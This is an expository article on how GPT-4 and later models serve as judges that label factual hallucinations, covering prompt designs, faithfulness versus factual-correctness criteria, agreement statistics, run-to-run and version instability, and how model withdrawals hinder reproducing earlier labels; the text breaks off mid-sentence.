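# GPT-4 as a judge of factual hallucination: how the method works and how far its labels can be trusted

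## How a language model labels hallucinations

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, sometimes produces fluent text that is false or that departs from the document it was meant to work from. Researchers call such content a hallucination. To measure how often a model hallucinates, someone has to mark the hallucinations in its answers. People can do this, but it is slow and costs money. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) spent about $4 checking each machine-written biography. Researchers therefore often prompt a second language model, called the judge, to label or score the first model's output. For several years the usual judge was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

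A judge's labels supply a hallucination rate and also serve as the answer key for hallucination detectors, which predict whether an output is hallucinated from a signal that is easier to obtain, such as how uncertain the model was at each word. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) built such a detector around what they call an oracle, a function that returns 1 for a hallucination and 0 for anything else. The oracle can be a human expert or a judge, and the detector inherits whatever definition of hallucination the oracle applies. A label source is anything that fills this role, such as a person, a judge or a mechanical score of word overlap between two texts. Researchers use the labels as a gold standard when they treat them as the truth and score everything else against them.

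The first difficulty in labeling hallucinations is that researchers define the word differently. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Summarization researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. As models began to answer questions without a source document, the word came to cover false statements as well. Liu and colleagues give an example in which these definitions conflict. A model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and when asked where Holmes lives, it answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while a question-answering researcher might call it correct.

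*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) treats factuality and hallucination as distinct concepts, on the grounds that checking factuality requires an outside authority, while checking for hallucination requires only the evidence the model was supposed to use. Most of the literature uses "hallucination" more broadly, for any content in a model's output that is false or that its source does not support. Researchers who use the broad sense have to specify whether they are counting false content or unsupported content.

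### From prompt to label

To use a language model as a judge, a researcher writes a prompt with blanks. A script fills these with the question, the output to be labelled and, usually, something to check the output against, such as a source document or a reference answer (the answer supplied with a test question). The prompt also includes a criterion for the label and the format the reply must follow. The judge generates a reply, and the script extracts the label and repeats the process for the next output.

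*ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (Luo, Xie and Ananiadou, 2023) contains an early prompt for judging summaries that is only a few lines long. It defines consistency as "all information in the summary is supported by the article" and instructs the judge to answer yes or no on whether a summary is consistent with an article. The judge, a version of the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT, sometimes replied instead that a summary was "partially consistent" or "mostly consistent". Luo and colleagues chose to count all such replies as inconsistent. That was reasonable, but a more lenient reading would have produced fewer hallucination labels.

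The form of the label also matters. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compares judges that return a plain correct or incorrect, a grade on a five-step scale, and a score anywhere between 0 and 1. Finer scales let the judge give partial credit to answers that deserve none. In OpenAI's *Custom LLM as a Judge to Detect Hallucinations with Braintrust* (2024), a tutorial for programmers, the judge (the later model GPT-4o) rates answers from 1 to 10 against an expert answer. It gave partial credit to a number of the 270 deliberately made-up answers generated with another prompt, though all of them deserved the lowest mark. The tutorial then replaces the scale with five lettered options, each with its own description.

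A third label, for answers that assert nothing, can change which model looks better. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions on which the judge grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-4o got 38.2% correct and 60.8% incorrect, and did not attempt the remaining 1%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% correct and 36.1% incorrect, and did not attempt the remaining 35%. GPT-4o would rank higher if the only labels were "correct" and "not correct", but Claude hallucinated far less often if hallucination means a wrong assertion.

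### Four arrangements

Judges differ most in what they check an output against.

**The judge's own knowledge.** *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gave the judge a question and an answer, and told it to rely on a list of hallucination types and "the world knowledge". One example in the prompt asks which U.S. highway gives access to Zilpo Road in Kentucky. The prompt gives no facts to check the answer against, so the judge must already know them. This method works for any question and costs little, but gaps in the judge's knowledge can cause wrong labels. ChatGPT, as judge, classified 62.59% of the question-answering items correctly, where guessing would give about 50%. Adding relevant facts from Wikipedia to the prompt raised the figure to 76.83%. The items were harder than those a judge would ordinarily see, because ChatGPT had written the false answers and selected the most plausible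 ones. Still, the gain suggests that much of the difficulty came from missing knowledge rather than a failure to follow the task.

The judge can be given a reference answer to compare with the answer it is labeling. If the question asks who won an award in 2010, the judge only has to check whether the two names match, so it does not need to know the winner. SimpleQA works this way. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) describes the same method in Farquhar and colleagues' 2024 tests of sentence-length answers. There, GPT-4 decided whether a proposed answer meant the same as the expected one, and did not separately check whether it was true.

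The SimpleQA prompt has well over a page of instructions for comparing two short answers. The judge must ignore capitalization and word order, accept misspelt names, and mark a wrong answer as incorrect even when the model hedges it. Wei and colleagues read 300 gradings by hand and disagreed with the judge on two. However, they had written each question to have a single indisputable answer, which makes judging about as easy as it can be. *Cortex* (2026) still grades SimpleQA answers with the same three labels, but uses a shorter prompt.

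Luo and colleagues have the judge check the text against **a source document** alone. This suits both summaries and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents that a search has fetched. In *FaithBench*, a collection of summaries that experts labelled by hand, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) used the same prompt template for GPT-4 and several other judges.

**Claim by claim.** Long answers raise a different problem, because a biography with one wrong date is not as bad as a biography that is invented from start to finish. Min and colleagues therefore break an answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each carry one piece of information, and check each against a knowledge source such as Wikipedia. In the automated version a language model does the splitting, a search retrieves relevant passages, and a language model decides whether they support the statement.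 If $A_y$ is the list of atomic facts in the answer $y$, and $K$ is the knowledge source, the score of the answer is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{c \in A_y} \mathbf{1}[K \text{ supports } c]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. A model's score is the average over the prompts that it answers. In one illustration by Min and colleagues, two answers score 66.7% and 10.0%, where a single strict label for the whole answer would give both of them zero.

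The method assumes that every atomic fact counts equally, that there is no reasonable dispute over whether the source supports a fact, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, makes the same assumptions. The score also doesn't account for what an answer leaves out, so a model can raise it by writing less or by declining to write about obscure people.

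When a judge labels each claim separately, its results can be reported as two rates. According to *HalluLens* (2025), the later benchmark HaluEval 2.0 gives both the share of hallucinated statements within each response and the share of responses that contain at least one. The two rates can differ widely. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, 64% of answers with twenty claims will contain a false one. The rates can also rank models differently. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of errors in ordinary use, 12.9% of GPT-4o's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.7% of o3's. But 22.0% of o3's responses had at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 20.6% of GPT-4o's.

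Researchers also combine these arrangements. One prompt in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* has the judge compare an answer with the reference answers first, and consult a separate factual note only if none matches.

### Faithfulness and factual correctness

In every arrangement, the judge needs a rule for claims that its evidence neither confirms nor refutes. The rule can test for faithfulness or for factual correctness. An output is faithful if the given source or reference answer supports every claim in it, and factually correct if none of its claims are false, whether or not the source or reference mentions them.

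Valjakka and colleagues give each criterion a formula, for the setting of questions with short reference answers. Let $a$ be a model's answer, $c$ a single claim in it, and $R$ the set of reference answers. $R \models c$ means that the reference gives sufficient evidence for the claim, $R \not\models c$ that it does not, and $R \models \neg c$ that it contradicts the claim. Both formulas return 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. In slightly simplified notation:

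$$y_{\text{faith}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R \not\models c \text{ for at least one claim } c \text{ in } a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if, for at least one claim } c \text{ in } a, \text{ either } R \models \neg c \text{ or } c \text{ is specific and untrue} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An answer fails on faithfulness if it contains even one claim that the reference does not support. It fails on factual correctness only if the reference contradicts one of its claims or if it gets a specific detail wrong, such as a name, date or number. A vague or evasive answer such as "I am not sure" may be useless, but it passes because it is not a hallucination.

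Valjakka and colleagues distinguish four cases. Suppose that the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference answer is "Paris".

| Model's answer | What it contains | By faithfulness | By factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris." | correct answer alone | sound | sound |
| "Paris, founded in 1887." | correct answer, false detail | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| "Lyon." | wrong answer | hallucinated | hallucinated |
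| "Paris, which lies on the Seine." | correct answer, true detail | hallucinated | sound |

The criteria give different results only for the claim about the Seine. The answer gives the river's location correctly, but the claim is unfaithful because the one-word reference doesn't support it.

The disagreement runs in one direction because a true reference cannot support a false claim. Every answer that fails on factual correctness therefore also fails on faithfulness, but a correct answer can fail on faithfulness too if it adds details that the reference doesn't contain. If a test is meant to measure factual correctness and the judge applies faithfulness perfectly instead, its only errors will be false positives, which are correct outputs labeled as hallucinated. Models that tend to add details will be affected most.

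The argument holds only if the reference answer is true, and some reference answers are wrong. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the items in SimpleQA are faulty because the question is ambiguous, sources conflict or there is more than one right answer. If a reference answer is wrong, a response that repeats the mistake agrees with the reference but is still false.

A summary can be true but unfaithful to its source document. Bao and colleagues imagine a passage that says water has a smell and a summary that says "water is odorless". This summary should pass if factual correctness has its plain meaning. But the second formula would flag it if the passage were used as $R$, because the formula flags any contradiction with the reference, even when the statement is true. That shortcut is sensible for a quiz with a reliable answer key, which is what Valjakka and colleagues had in mind,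 but it does not carry over to arbitrary documents.

Faithfulness is not an inferior criterion. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract wants to know what is in the contract, and a true remark from elsewhere may mislead them about it. Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries and retrieved documents, but they object to using it in tests of factual correctness without saying so. Bao and colleagues apply a softer version of faithfulness. They separate "unwanted" hallucinations from "benign" and "questionable" ones. The passage does not support benign hallucinations, but a reader would accept them based on common knowledge or logic. Questionable ones are those on which people may reasonably disagree.

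Claims that nobody can check are hard to label under either criterion. Liu and colleagues would mark them as unknown, not as hallucinated. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, classifies claims that no available source can verify as "factual fabrication", a type of hallucination. The people who labelled ChatGPT's responses for Li and colleagues also treated unverifiable content as hallucinated. The same problem arises in claim-by-claim checking. Min and colleagues examined 30 statements that their human labellers had marked as unsupported by Wikipedia. Seven of the labels were based on the whole page, often because it didn't mention something that it should have mentioned if true. A film role's absence from an actor's page is decent evidence that the claim is false, but the page doesn't directly contradict it.

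A single sentence in the prompt can determine which criterion the judge applies. In their faithfulness prompt, Valjakka and colleagues count every claim "not supported by, or contradicted by, the reference answer" as a hallucination. In their factual-correctness prompt, they warn the judge that a claim can be absent from the reference without contradicting it. Most of the judges they tested labelled quite differently under the two prompts.

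Two OpenAI prompts that compare an answer with a reference treat added detail differently. In the programmers' tutorial, option B is for an answer that contains more than the expert answer and is fully consistent with it, and the scoring code gives option B zero, the same as a disagreement. The SimpleQA prompt's examples of correct answers include one that names Barack Obama's two daughters and adds their dates of birth, which the reference lacks. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris, which lies on the Seine" would therefore count as a hallucination in the tutorial and as correct in SimpleQA.

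The SimpleQA rule also differs slightly from factual correctness. Wei and colleagues define a correct answer as one that fully contains the reference answer without contradicting it. By that definition, "Paris, founded in 1887" should pass, since the reference contains no founding date. *Cortex* closes this gap in principle by labelling any answer that "adds a false claim" as "incorrect". But the judge is still given only the question, the reference and the answer, so to catch the false date it must rely on its own knowledge, which has the weakness that Li and colleagues found. Without further evidence, any judge that assesses factual correctness by comparison with a reference must rely partly on its own knowledge.

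### Measuring agreement with people

To test a judge, researchers usually have people label the same outputs and compare the two sets of labels. Suppose people label 100 of 1,000 answers as hallucinated, and the judge flags 40 of those 100 and 20 of the other 900.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: hallucinated | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| People: sound | 20 | 880 | 900 |
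| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of answers on which the labels match, here (40 + 880) / 1,000, or 92%. That is only two percentage points above the 90% that a judge would score by passing every answer.

Sensitivity and specificity measure separately the two kinds of error that accuracy combines. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated outputs that the judge flags, here 40 of 100, or 40%. Specificity is the share of sound outputs that it passes, here 880 of 900, or 97.8%. The judge rarely flags a sound output, but it misses most of the hallucinations. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two measures, here 68.9%. The judge that passes everything gets 50%, the same as random guessing. Luo and colleagues used balanced accuracy because their six test sets were so imbalanced. The share of items with the positive label ranged from 6.6% in one set to 90.6% in another, so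 always giving the more common label would have scored above 90% accuracy on both.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance in a different way. It asks how much two labellers agree beyond what they would if each handed out labels at random, at their usual rates. In the example people flag 10% of answers and the judge flags 6%. By chance alone, both would flag 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.6% of the answers and both would pass 0.90 × 0.94 = 84.6%, which makes an expected agreement of 85.2%. Kappa is the actual agreement above that level, as a share of the most that was possible:

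$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.852}{1 - 0.852} \approx 0.46$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

The same raw agreement can therefore correspond to very different kappas. Two human labellers in the study by Valjakka and colleagues agreed on 90.3% of 300 answers, slightly less than the 92% above, yet their kappa was 0.808 because hallucinations were common in that material and chance would have produced only about 50% agreement. A judge's kappa also changes with the hallucination rate. If the judge in the table kept its sensitivity and specificity but labelled 500 hallucinated and 500 sound answers, its balanced accuracy would stay at 68.9%, while its kappa would fall to about 0.38. One should hesitate to compare kappas from datasets with very different hallucination rates.

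Papers also often report precision, the share of the judge's flags that are right (40 of 60, or 67%, in the table). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which is 0.50 here. Macro-F1 averages this with the corresponding score for the sound answers (0.96), which gives 0.73. For more than two labellers, researchers use relatives of Cohen's kappa such as Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. If a judge gives scores instead of labels, they may report the correlation with human scores. Hallucination detectors also produce scores, and the usual measure for them is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

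All of these measures can hide whether the judge flags too many or too few hallucinations, so Valjakka and colleagues also report the hallucination rate from the judge's labels minus the rate from the human labels. In the table, this difference is 6% − 10%, or −4 percentage points. A judge that instead flagged every true elaboration could have the same kappa but a positive difference.

To check the reference answers in SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions. The judge marked 56 of these answers as incorrect, but when the researchers reviewed the 56 by hand, 15 turned out to be correct. Those 15 mistakes were only 1.5% of all the answers, but more than a quarter of those marked incorrect. The researchers did not report a similar check of the 944 answers that the judge had passed, so its sensitivity in this exercise is unknown.

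## How GPT-4 became the usual judge, and why its labels can no longer be reproduced

OpenAI was already using GPT-4 to judge hallucinations when it released the model in March 2023. In the safety assessment attached to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it distinguished closed-domain hallucinations, which are unfaithful to a text the model was told to rely on, from open-domain ones, which are confident false statements about the world made without a given text.

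OpenAI measured closed-domain hallucinations partly with human evaluators and partly with GPT-4 as a "zero-shot classifier", which was given instructions but no labelled examples. For open-domain hallucinations, it collected real outputs that had been flagged as false, reviewed them, and compiled factual versions where it could, to use as a reference. OpenAI therefore described GPT-4 as a judge only for closed-domain hallucinations, where the prompt contains everything the judge needs, but other researchers soon used it more widely.

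On these internal tests, GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones. OpenAI did not report how often GPT-4 agreed with the human evaluators, so outsiders could not tell how much the 29-point lead depended on GPT-4's labels for its own outputs.

### The MT-Bench agreement study

The agreement figures that researchers later cited came from another group, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023). In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, they tested whether GPT-4 could stand in for people when comparing chatbots. Six models answered the questions in their test set, MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, math and roleplay, each with a follow-up. The researchers showed pairs of answers to 58 people, mostly graduate students,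 who cast about 3,000 votes for the better answer or a tie. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time. An answer won only if GPT-4 preferred it both times, and inconsistent verdicts counted as ties.

They defined agreement as the probability that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen person give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. These are the results for the opening questions, without the follow-ups:

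| | Ties counted | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Chance | 33% | 50% |

The 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people became the well-known figure because it is higher than the 81% between two people. But these figures leave out ties, which removes more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people, presumably the hardest ones. With ties counted, two people agreed slightly more often on the follow-up questions (67%) than GPT-4 and a person did (66%).

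A judge can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being a better judge than they are. Suppose that each person sides with the majority with probability $p$, independently of the others and equally often on every question. Two people then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which comes to 81% when $p$ is about 0.89. A judge that always gave the majority's verdict would therefore agree with a random person 89% of the time. By this rough calculation GPT-4, at 85%, followed the majority well but not perfectly.

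Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. In a sample of 3,000 votes, GPT-4 agreed with the users 87% of the time when ties were left out and 64% when they were counted. On MT-Bench, agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

All these figures measure preference rather than factual accuracy. If a voter and GPT-4 both prefer a clear, friendly answer that contains a false date, that counts as agreement. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that they had combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one verdict. They expected the same method to work for assessing honesty with a modified prompt, but did not test this.

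One small experiment in the study used math questions, which have right and wrong answers. GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 judgments on ten questions. The number fell to 3 when GPT-4 first solved each problem separately and then received its own solution as a reference answer. Although the sample was small, this result was more informative than the 85% for anyone who wanted to use GPT-4 to label hallucinations, because it showed that GPT-4 could solve a problem correctly and still accept a wrong answer to it.

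### The spread of GPT-4 labels

GPT-4 soon became a source of labels for research on hallucination detectors. The most prominent example appeared in *Nature*. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, wanted to detect what they called confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Their method has a model answer the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall into one group. If $p_i$ is the probability that an answer falls into group $i$, the semantic entropy is

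$$-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

This value is zero if every answer means the same thing, and it grows as the answers spread over more groups. A high value means the model may be making something up.

According to Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-4 supplied the labels for the tests on sentence-length answers. Its mistakes would therefore have affected the detector's measured accuracy, even though the detector doesn't depend on GPT-4.

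Researchers were still using GPT-4 as a judge in March 2026. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, to predict, before the model produced a word, whether it would hallucinate. Eight models each answered 10,000 questions, and GPT-4 labelled the answers by comparing them with reference answers. The researchers trained the probes on four fifths of the labelled examples and tested them on the rest. The best probes reached an AUROC of about 0.93. That figure measures how well a probe predicts GPT-4's labels, which is the same as predicting hallucinations only to the extent that the labels are correct.

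Kogilathota and colleagues cite the MT-Bench study to justify using a judge at all, though they also checked a sample of GPT-4's labels against human ones. The MT-Bench result is about which chatbot people prefer, but it had become the standard reference for labelling false statements about pictures.

Cost is the most obvious reason for GPT-4's popularity. The eight models in *HALP* gave some 80,000 answers, and at one minute per answer a person would need about eight months of full-time work to label them. Model judges cost very little by comparison. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) reports a total project cost of $51.82, or less than three cents a run, for 1,920 runs of a system that writes medical answers, checks them claim by claim and corrects them.

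Easy access also helped GPT-4 become the usual judge. It ran on OpenAI's servers, so researchers needed no special hardware, only an account and a short script. Groups that could not have recruited 58 graduate students could use the same judge as everyone else. Zheng and colleagues also pointed out that a model judge can output explanations with its verdicts, which makes them easier to inspect than bare scores.

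GPT-4 also had little competition in 2023. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-3.5 and the first version of Claude changed their verdicts more often than GPT-4 when the answers swapped places. Using models as judges then became a convention. Zheng and colleagues had predicted that model judges "could become a new standard", and *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) described them as the dominant way to evaluate open-ended text. Anyone who wanted to compare a new detector with an older one had a good reason to keep the same judge.

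Cost, access and convention are reasons to use a judge, but they do not show that its labels are right. They also made much research depend on a product that one company controlled.

### Labels that change between identical runs

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how randomly it picks. At a temperature of 1, a token with a 30% probability is picked about 30% of the time. At 0, the model always picks the most probable token. Researchers who want reproducible labels therefore usually set the temperature to 0 and request one fixed version of the model.

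Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested how steady two of OpenAI's smaller models are as judges. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini each compared the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times at the default temperature of 1. For each pair Yagubyan calculated a flip rate, the share of runs that departed from the most common verdict:

$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

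Here $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_{\text{tie}}$ are the numbers of runs that favored answer A, favored answer B or ended in a tie, and $N$ is the total number of runs. If 43 of 50 runs favor A and 7 favor B, the flip rate is 14%. The average flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 mini never changed its verdict on 10 of the 29 pairs, but its flip rate was above 20% on 8 others.

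At a temperature of 0, the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of nearly equal quality, so ordinary material would probably give lower rates. In the main experiment, Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some of those flips may reflect the order rather than chance.

Ayyagari ran a larger test, with four judges and ten identical runs at a temperature of 0. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts from real users, the flip rate was 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the items where Gemini's verdict ever changed, its flip rate was about 40%, which implies that its verdict never changed on roughly seven items in eight.

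A judge can vary even at a temperature of 0, probably because of how companies run these models. Ayyagari adopts this explanation as a hypothesis from earlier work. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the sum of many numbers depends very slightly on the order in which they are added. That order can change with the hardware and with the other customers' requests the server is handling at the same time. The difference is usually too small to matter, but if two words are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model outputs, and everything the model writes afterwards may then differ.

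These experiments measured preferences between two answers. Hallucination labels should be steadier, since many answers are plainly right or wrong, and there is some evidence for this. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), judges graded answers to TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, five times at a temperature of 0, and their verdicts were consistent. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) reports that models rarely give the same full response ten times in a row, but that the answer a script extracts is often more stable, so a judge may word its reasoning differently each time and still give the same label.

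Labels look less stable on harder tasks. In the cardiology system that Masimov and colleagues tested, GPT-4.1 mini checked each medical claim against passages from European treatment guidelines. A single run caught between 35.6% and 41.2% of the known hallucinations, while three runs together caught between 71% and 80%. Three independent runs that each caught 38% would together catch about 76%, so the actual runs overlapped little more than they would have by chance. The judge may not be responsible for all of this variation, because the figures describe the whole system and an earlier stage could have changed what the judge had to label. Whatever the cause, one run does not give a full list of the hallucinations this system can find.

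How much the flips matter depends on what the labels are for. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are so borderline that the judge might as well toss a coin. The number of these that it flags will vary from run to run with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{50 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 3.5$$

so the hallucination rate will typically move by about a third of a percentage point. Ayyagari found the same averaging in practice. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, the set of top-ranked models was identical in all ten runs, whatever the cutoff. The averaging has limits, though, because the two Claude Sonnet judges produced a different top three or top five in about half of the comparisons between runs.

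Averaging helps less when researchers use the labels as an answer key for individual outputs. The usual remedy then is to ask the judge several times and take the majority label. For Yagubyan's closely matched pairs, it took 11 runs on average for the majority to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. That makes labelling 11 times as expensive, and it removes only random variation, so any mistake the judge makes every time will remain in the majority label.

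None of these studies re-ran the original GPT-4 as a judge of hallucinations, and its run-to-run variation on that task would now be hard to measure.

### Changes between versions

The model called "GPT-4" also changed over time. OpenAI offered one version from March 2023 and another from June 2023, and *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared them on the same tasks. In the most widely quoted result, both versions were asked to reason step by step about whether a number is prime. The March version was right 84.0% of the time and the June version 51.1%.

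The details suggest that much of this drop came from a change in how the model responded to the instruction to reason step by step, rather than from a broad loss of ability. The June version had stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to about 4. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%. The June version also called almost all of the 1,000 numbers composite, and since half were prime, that alone gives an accuracy of about 50%.

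That is a problem for a judge, because its prompt consists largely of instructions. Chen and colleagues also told the models to answer "[yes]" or "[no]", in square brackets, much as a labelling prompt might. The March version followed this instruction 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%. The June version still used the brackets but capitalized the first letter of the answer. A person would hardly notice the change, but a script that looked for the exact lower-case word would have missed nearly every label.

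Similar formatting problems affected other tasks, sometimes in the opposite direction. In one test, a program used GPT-4 to search Wikipedia and answer questions that required several facts. GPT-4's rate of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June, partly because the March version often didn't follow the format the program expected, so the program reported an error even when the model had found the answer.

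Average scores can also hide changes in individual answers. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the June version corrected some mistakes and made new ones. If a judge changed in the same way, about one label in eight would be different, while the overall hallucination rate might barely move.

Chen and colleagues compared this drift with ordinary run-to-run variation, though for GPT-3.5 and not GPT-4. Two runs of the same version disagreed on 2.8% of survey questions for the March model and 7.0% for the June model. Between the two versions, 27% of the answers changed. The study did not test either model as a judge, so it does not show how many hallucination labels would have differed. But it shows that two papers could both name GPT-4 as their judge and have used models that behaved very differently.

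OpenAI can switch a general name such as "gpt-4" to a newer version of the model. This still causes trouble with recent models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. Researchers can avoid such switches by requesting a dated version, such as gpt-4-0613 from June 2023, but only for as long as OpenAI keeps that version running.

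### The withdrawal of GPT-4

In 2026 OpenAI emailed its customers a list of models it planned to shut down. The email, reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gave October 23, 2026 as the date for gpt-4-0613, GPT-4 Turbo and the first version of GPT-4o. OpenAI had already shut down the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on March 26, according to a list that a forum user compiled. On October 27, Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era*, an article in the Brazilian magazine *BIT*, that OpenAI had switched off the old GPT-4 versions. By mid-November they no longer appeared on the company's list of upcoming shutdowns.

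| Model | Shutdown date |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | March 26, 2026 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | October 23, 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | October 23, 2026 |
| GPT-4o, first version | October 23, 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | October 23, 2026 |
| GPT-5 and o3 | December 11, 2026 |
| GPT-4o, two later versions, and GPT-4o mini | January 14, 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | January 14, 2027 |

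After a shutdown, a model is no longer available through the standard API, the interface that lets other programs use it. OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep access by asking its sales team about dedicated capacity. That might suit a company whose product depends on an old model, but it is unlikely to help a graduate student who wants to check a table in someone else's paper.

Researchers who replaced GPT-4 mostly chose its smaller, cheaper successors, which OpenAI is also withdrawing. Villani and colleagues tested ten models on eight sets of questions for their entropy-based detector, and took all of their roughly 40,000 labels from GPT-4.1 nano. Their paper appeared in May 2026, and OpenAI withdrew that model five months later. Masimov and colleagues published their cardiology study in November 2026, two months before the shutdown date of its judge, GPT-4.1 mini. *ToolHACE*,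 an October 2026 dataset of model answers based on the output of software tools, includes tests of GPT-4o as a hallucination detector. OpenAI will withdraw the last versions of GPT-4o in January.

Google, like OpenAI, retires models quickly. Ayyagari, who used Gemini and Claude models as judges, had planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older version, but the older one disappeared from Google's cloud platform during the study.

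Replacing one judge with another can change many labels. Masimov and colleagues had a second judge re-examine 906 of the first one's decisions. The two agreed on whether to flag a claim 74.2% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.505. Yagubyan's two judges agreed on 76% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.51. Both sets contained a lot of difficult material, so these figures should not be applied to simple questions with one-word answers. On difficult material, someone who repeats an old experiment with a new judge and gets a different result will not know whether the original finding was wrong or the change of judge caused the difference.

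OpenAI advises customers who are changing models to send representative requests to both the old and new models and compare the outputs. This is good advice for researchers too, since it shows how many labels the change would alter, but it works only while both models are running. Researchers have a few weeks left to do this with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and they can no longer do it with the original GPT-4 without special access.

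Others can still check GPT-4's labels if the original researchers published every output with its label. They can have people or newer judges label the same outputs and count the disagreements. If the researchers published only a hallucination rate or an AUROC, nobody can trace the result back to individual labels. Anyone who keeps a copy of a judge with public weights, such as the Llama model in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, can keep running it after its developer withdraws it, but GPT-4's weights were never public.

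## Comparisons with human labels

While GPT-4 and its successors were in use, several groups had people and a judge label the same outputs and counted the disagreements. One study found perfect agreement, while another found almost no relation between the judge's scores and the human ones. Most of these groups used ordinary test material, whereas FaithBench chose items that were hard to label.

### Six kinds of metric on dialogue and quiz questions

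Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison, in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, and concluded that GPT-4 gave the best overall results. However, they note in an appendix that the judge they call "GPT-4" throughout was gpt-4o-mini, so their study is evidence about GPT-4o mini.

They tested six kinds of metric. The simplest count the words an output shares with a reference or source text. Others compare the meaning of the two texts, using a language model's numerical representations of words. The third kind is UniEval, a set of trained evaluators, one of which scores factual consistency. The fourth, Q², generates questions about an output and checks whether the source text gives the same answers. The fifth kind labels each output directly, using either the judge or Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue to recognize unfaithful responses. The last is an ensemble of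 five of the other scores, including the judge's.

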